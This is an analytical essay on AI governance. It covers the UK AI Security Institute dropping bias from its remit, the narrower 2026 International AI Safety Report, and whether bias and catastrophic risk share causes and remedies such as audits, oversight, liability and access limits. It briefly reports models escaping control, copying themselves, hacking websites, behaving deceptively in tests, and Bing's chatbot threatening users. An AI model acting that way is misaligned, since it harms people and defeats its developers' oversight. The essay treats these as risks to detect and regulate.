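The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. DSIT listed four subjects for its early tests: dangerous uses, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society, which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. The institute also published a case study on bias, according to a summary by the Inclusive Design Research Centre.

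On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute's founding paper contradicts him, because the original remit included bias, which Kyle removed.

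Concern about catastrophe was probably part of the reason for the change. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would study the "most serious risks", and cited a report led by Bengio on the possibility that AI models themselves could pose a danger. Critics had warned about this kind of ranking by seriousness. But the government's announcement was mainly about national security, crime and economic growth. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is clearly a present harm. Kyle distinguished security from fairness more than future harms from present ones. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the change as a turn towards defence, which is a different complaint from the one about extinction.

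The AI Security Institute did not drop every social question. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Alarm about catastrophe in 2023 probably helped create the institute. If so, that alarm gave researchers a new place to work on bias, and the institute dropped that work fifteen months later mostly for other reasons.

#### The International AI Safety Report

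The second case involves Bengio more directly, because he chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had thirteen sections on risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has eight. Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the global divide in AI research no longer have their own sections. One new section covers human autonomy, including loneliness among some users of AI companions.

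The 2026 edition therefore covers fewer present harms and includes a note about its narrower scope. It still covers some, including scams, fake sexual images, unreliable advice and effects on jobs.

The sections on catastrophic risks also shrank, which suggests that they did not push these subjects out. Going by the tables of contents, loss of control went from ten pages in 2025 to eight in 2026, and biological and chemical weapons went from nine to seven. The report became much shorter, and the 38 pages that the six dropped sections had filled did not go to other subjects. Most of the pages cut were on present harms, and loss of control rose from about 11 percent of the pages on risks to about 16 percent.

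Bengio explains in the foreword that, after wide consultation, the writers chose to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Uncertainty is highest there, so a careful review is most useful, and the United Nations panel could deal with broader concerns. This is a sensible way to divide up scientific work, but it has the odd consequence that a harm can be left out because the evidence for it is good. Nor was the focus on the frontier neutral, since Bengio and colleagues took it from the Bletchley summit's declaration, which had singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity. Concern about catastrophe seems to have shaped the category of emerging risks, even if it did not dominate the report.

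The same reasoning has now appeared three times. In 2023 the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* left bias and misinformation to other international processes. In 2025 Kyle left bias to other parts of his department, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues left it to bodies such as the UN panel. Each decision is defensible on its own if someone else does the work. A programme that supports new ways of reducing bias is useful, but it does not replace having government scientists test the newest models for bias.

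Leaving a subject out of an official review can also weaken the case of people who campaign on it. When Kyle narrowed the British institute's remit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carried a longer statement, in which the Ada Lovelace Institute quoted Bengio's 2025 report to show that discrimination by AI was well established. The 2026 edition has no section on bias that campaigners could cite for that argument.

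## Whether both concerns share causes and call for the same measures

If bias and catastrophic risk have the same causes, people who learn to prevent one also learn something about preventing the other. In that case, officials who leave bias to another department are wrong to assume that they lose little by separating the two.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023) argued that present harms and catastrophic risks have common causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August *TIME* essay. The two academics had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, and the complaint they heard most often was that it distracted people from present harms. They replied that the two problems "share a common core", and that setting them against each other makes this core harder to address.

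### Two root causes

According to Brauner and Chan, one cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their makers intend. Their example is an algorithm that an American health system used to allocate care by need. It estimated need from the cost of care. Because of institutional racism, less money had gone to Black patients in the past, so the algorithm discriminated against them.

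The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which encourages organisations to use AI without enough checks. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles that AI systems had helped create, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty.

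Brauner and Chan expect the same causes to lead to catastrophe once AI surpasses people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology. Organisations under competitive pressure would replace expensive workers with AI, until AI systems controlled much of the economy and the armed forces. If those systems pursued goals that conflicted with humanity's, people could lose control of their future or die out.

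The health-care algorithm resembles that scenario. Its designers had it predict cost when they wanted to know need. Bengio makes the general point in his 2023 FAQ that a measure that seems to capture what people care about often stops doing so once an AI system optimises for it, and that the gap does more damage when the system is more powerful. But a health system can replace cost with a better measure of need. The fear about superhuman AI is that it may develop goals nobody chose and resist correction, and better measures alone would not prevent that.

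Many present harms come from AI systems that work as intended. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. By 2023 American police had used its system for nearly a million searches. Making that system more reliable would make it better at surveillance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) contrast safety researchers, who often look for a badly specified objective, with ethics researchers, who ask whose interests the objective represents.

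### The Dutch case

A risk profile only marks a family as suspicious, and what officials do next affects how much harm it causes. Suppose 100,000 families claim a benefit and 1 percent of them cheat. A program flags 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest families. It flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest families, so about 85 percent of the flagged families are innocent. The program does limited harm if officials treat a flag as a reason to check the paperwork, but if they treat it as proof, they punish nearly 5,000 innocent families, even though the program is working as its designers expected.

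Better software would produce fewer false accusations. But a rule that officials must check the evidence before accusing anyone would protect families whether the software was good or bad, without any progress in alignment. Brauner and Chan themselves say the tax authority had replaced human judgment with AI systems in the name of efficiency, and that was the institution's choice.

Weak accountability explains that choice better than competition does, because a tax authority has no rivals. As Brauner and Chan point out, the people most affected by welfare systems have had little say in their automation. Similarly, a laboratory that trains a dangerous model exposes people to a catastrophic risk they never agreed to. The argument for common causes is therefore more convincing when applied to organisations than to machines.

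### From common causes to common measures

Brauner and Chan propose four remedies. Governments should monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose. Independent auditors should examine AI laboratories, and regulators should enforce common standards. People should oversee critical decisions, and nobody should use AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons. Funding should shift from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. They acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

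The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, borrowed some of its proposals from people focused on present harms. Its one-page 2023 paper, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, endorses stricter legal liability and closer scrutiny of AI development, both of which the AI Now Institute had recommended. It also endorses human oversight of high-risk systems, a proposal from the European Union's draft AI Act.

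The paper explains how each proposal would help with both concerns. Rules on training data, for example, could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. They could also make an AI system less likely to learn the wrong goal, and slow what the center calls the dangerous pace of research on more powerful AI. An illustrator who doesn't care about the pace of research might still support such rules, and would be satisfied once companies paid for the pictures. The center would not be satisfied if those companies then continued their research as fast as before.

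### Audits and human oversight

Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope they will also catch AI systems that subvert human control or copy themselves. Auditors looking for either problem need access to systems that companies control, so a single law giving them access could serve both purposes.

Their tests would differ, though. A bias auditor has to choose a definition of fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21, many of them incompatible. The auditor also needs to know how people use the system, because the same model can be harmless in one job and discriminatory in another.

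An auditor checking for loss of control needs to examine a model before its release and may be looking for something rare. If a model tries to escape in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. By contrast, 1,000 decisions about each of two groups are plenty to detect a ten-point gap in error rates. An auditor who is good at finding discrimination could therefore certify a model that later escapes.

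Some techniques help with both concerns. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. This could reveal deception, as well as discrimination that depends on how the model reaches its decisions. But ethics and safety researchers want different things from an explanation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two fields' publications and finds that ethics researchers worry about explanations that are missing, inappropriate or impossible to act on, while safety researchers mostly want to understand, monitor and control the model.

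Human oversight has a similar limit. Caseworkers with the power to overrule the program and enough time to read each file could have protected many Dutch families. The Center for AI Safety hopes that people could also detect and disable a hazardous system before it did harm. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that direct supervision becomes impractical, and for some tasks impossible, as AI systems become more capable. Researchers are therefore developing other methods, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The additional caseworkers and right of appeal that a benefits office needs would do little to control a system that its supervisors don't understand.

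### Liability

Liability compensates people whom AI has harmed, and the threat of having to pay gives companies a reason to be careful. The AI Now Institute wanted to stop developers of general-purpose models from using disclaimers to pass all responsibility to the smaller firms that build on those models. The Center for AI Safety endorsed the idea because better liability rules could help to redress harm from misinformation and biased algorithms, and would encourage the companies that design AI systems to make safety a priority.

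For present harms, the main weakness of liability is that victims have to sue. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a regime relying heavily on lawsuits may fail people who cannot afford lawyers, and large groups whose members each suffer a small loss. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program may never know that a program was involved.

The main weakness of liability for catastrophic risks is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can cover at most 1 percent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody could sue. Liability can still discourage the smaller accidents that might precede a catastrophe, but irreversible harm calls for measures that apply beforehand, such as licences and tests before release. Curl and Rozenshtein note that regulators then have to predict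 the harm and may restrict too much.

### Corporate power and restricted access

Limits on corporate power are the hardest case, because some measures against loss of control make powerful companies more powerful. Bengio writes in the FAQ that safeguards must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". But he thinks not everyone should be allowed to develop or use superhuman AI, at least until its makers can show it is safe. Until then, he would consider keeping the code of the most powerful general systems secret.

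He argues for restricting access partly on the grounds that cutting the number of organisations with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by almost as much. If 10,000 organisations each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the combined risk would be about 9.5 percent. With only ten organisations, it would be 0.01 percent. However, this calculation assumes that each of the ten is no more dangerous than before, and leaves out what they might do with a power that nobody else has.

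Critics of large technology companies worry about concentrated power, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that restrictions on dangerous capabilities often require centralised power to enforce them. They also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. A few dominant companies could therefore weaken the rules meant to control their systems. Having many developers is also risky, because competitors may cut corners on safety and regulators have more firms to watch. People worried about catastrophe also disagree about how many developers there should be. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* says that many analysts of extinction risk want, or used to want, few players.

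Bengio would prefer neutral international organisations, rather than companies, to develop the most powerful AI systems. These organisations would combine the roles of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. He thinks everyone should share in the profits. In his 2024 post, he adds that governments could force AI companies to put independent scientists and representatives of civil society and the international community on their boards. Trusted researchers could inspect the code without taking it away. He also argues that publishing the code would not spread power as widely as supporters hope, because few organisations can afford to train the most advanced systems.

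The objection is that the restrictions are likely to come before the new institutions. A company can stop publishing its models immediately, but Bengio expects treaties to take years, if not decades. Until then, secrecy leaves control with the company. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper by Kapoor and colleagues arguing that models anyone can download are probably essential protection against a company changing its strategy. New board members would help only if they had enough votes to stop a release. Bengio's two aims are compatible if strong public institutions are in place when access is restricted, but otherwise his measure against loss of control worsens the concentration of power he opposes.

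Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, partly to avoid this problem. Their examples include using AI to find and repair software flaws, improving ventilation, developing vaccines faster and protecting whistleblowers. These measures help against attacks criminals can already carry out and against some possible catastrophes, without giving a few companies exclusive control.

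### Two fields that rarely work together

Designing shared measures would be easier if people in AI ethics and AI safety worked together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side with little engagement, 32 attacked the other field's approach, and 59 connected the two sets of concerns.

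The 95.4 percent doesn't measure hostility, since a paper on a new fairness metric has little reason to discuss extinction. The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. Still, the count of 59 papers would have to be far too low for there to be a common research programme.

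The fields share an interest in governance but approach it differently. Ethics researchers mainly want to hold someone accountable for harm, while safety researchers focus on making systems technically robust. Public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, appears in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics. It also appears in seven of the 26 confrontational papers from AI ethics. These numbers are small, and across all the papers that engaged with the other field, no theme differed significantly between ethics and safety.

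Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models against marginalised groups. They recommend studying such conflicts jointly.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, using 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between fields. Losing a few people could therefore cut much of the contact. However, 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers know something of both subjects even if they seldom write with people from the other field.

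One objection to Bengio's call for everyone who wants effective regulation to unite is that ethics and safety were never a single field, so there is nothing to reunite. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson admitted that he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he learned that the communities "despise each other". The LessWrong post *Alignment and safety part one* describes AI ethics as almost entirely separate even from the work of stopping self-driving cars from crashing, although people used to lump the two fields together.

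The objection is right about the history but doesn't much weaken Bengio's proposal. Trade unions and environmental groups can support the same law on factory fumes without belonging to the same movement. The objection matters more for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want "AI safety" to cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and surveillance. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect who is heard as an expert, so a wider definition should bring more people into political discussions. But a wider definition doesn't guarantee that organizations will work on all these harms, as the British institute showed when it dropped bias from its remit.

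### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent American state laws have mostly dealt with the two concerns separately. Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. By March 2026, the state had delayed these duties until at least June 2026. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

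Colorado and California both make companies plan for risks in advance. Colorado's duties depend on what a system is used for, while California's apply to developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 therefore does not cover a small firm's biased hiring program, and Colorado's act, which concerns discrimination, does not cover a model's escape from a laboratory. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that legislators will probably need many separate AI laws. Rules for developers suit harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the context, while rules for particular uses suit harms that depend on context, such as discrimination.

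The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closer to addressing both concerns at once. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

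The same documents could help with both concerns. Records of a failed safeguard might show both that a company misled its customers and how a model got out of its developers' control. Consumer protection laws clearly cover misleading customers. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general used such laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

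The FTC's legal authority fits loss of control less well. It covers unfair or deceptive conduct related to consumer harm, but an unreleased model has no customers, and the victims of its hacking may never have dealt with the company. It would also be hard to accuse a developer of deception if it openly warned of the danger and carried on. The FTC can collect evidence about both kinds of risk, but it would probably take a separate licensing law to require a laboratory to prove that a model is safe before training it.
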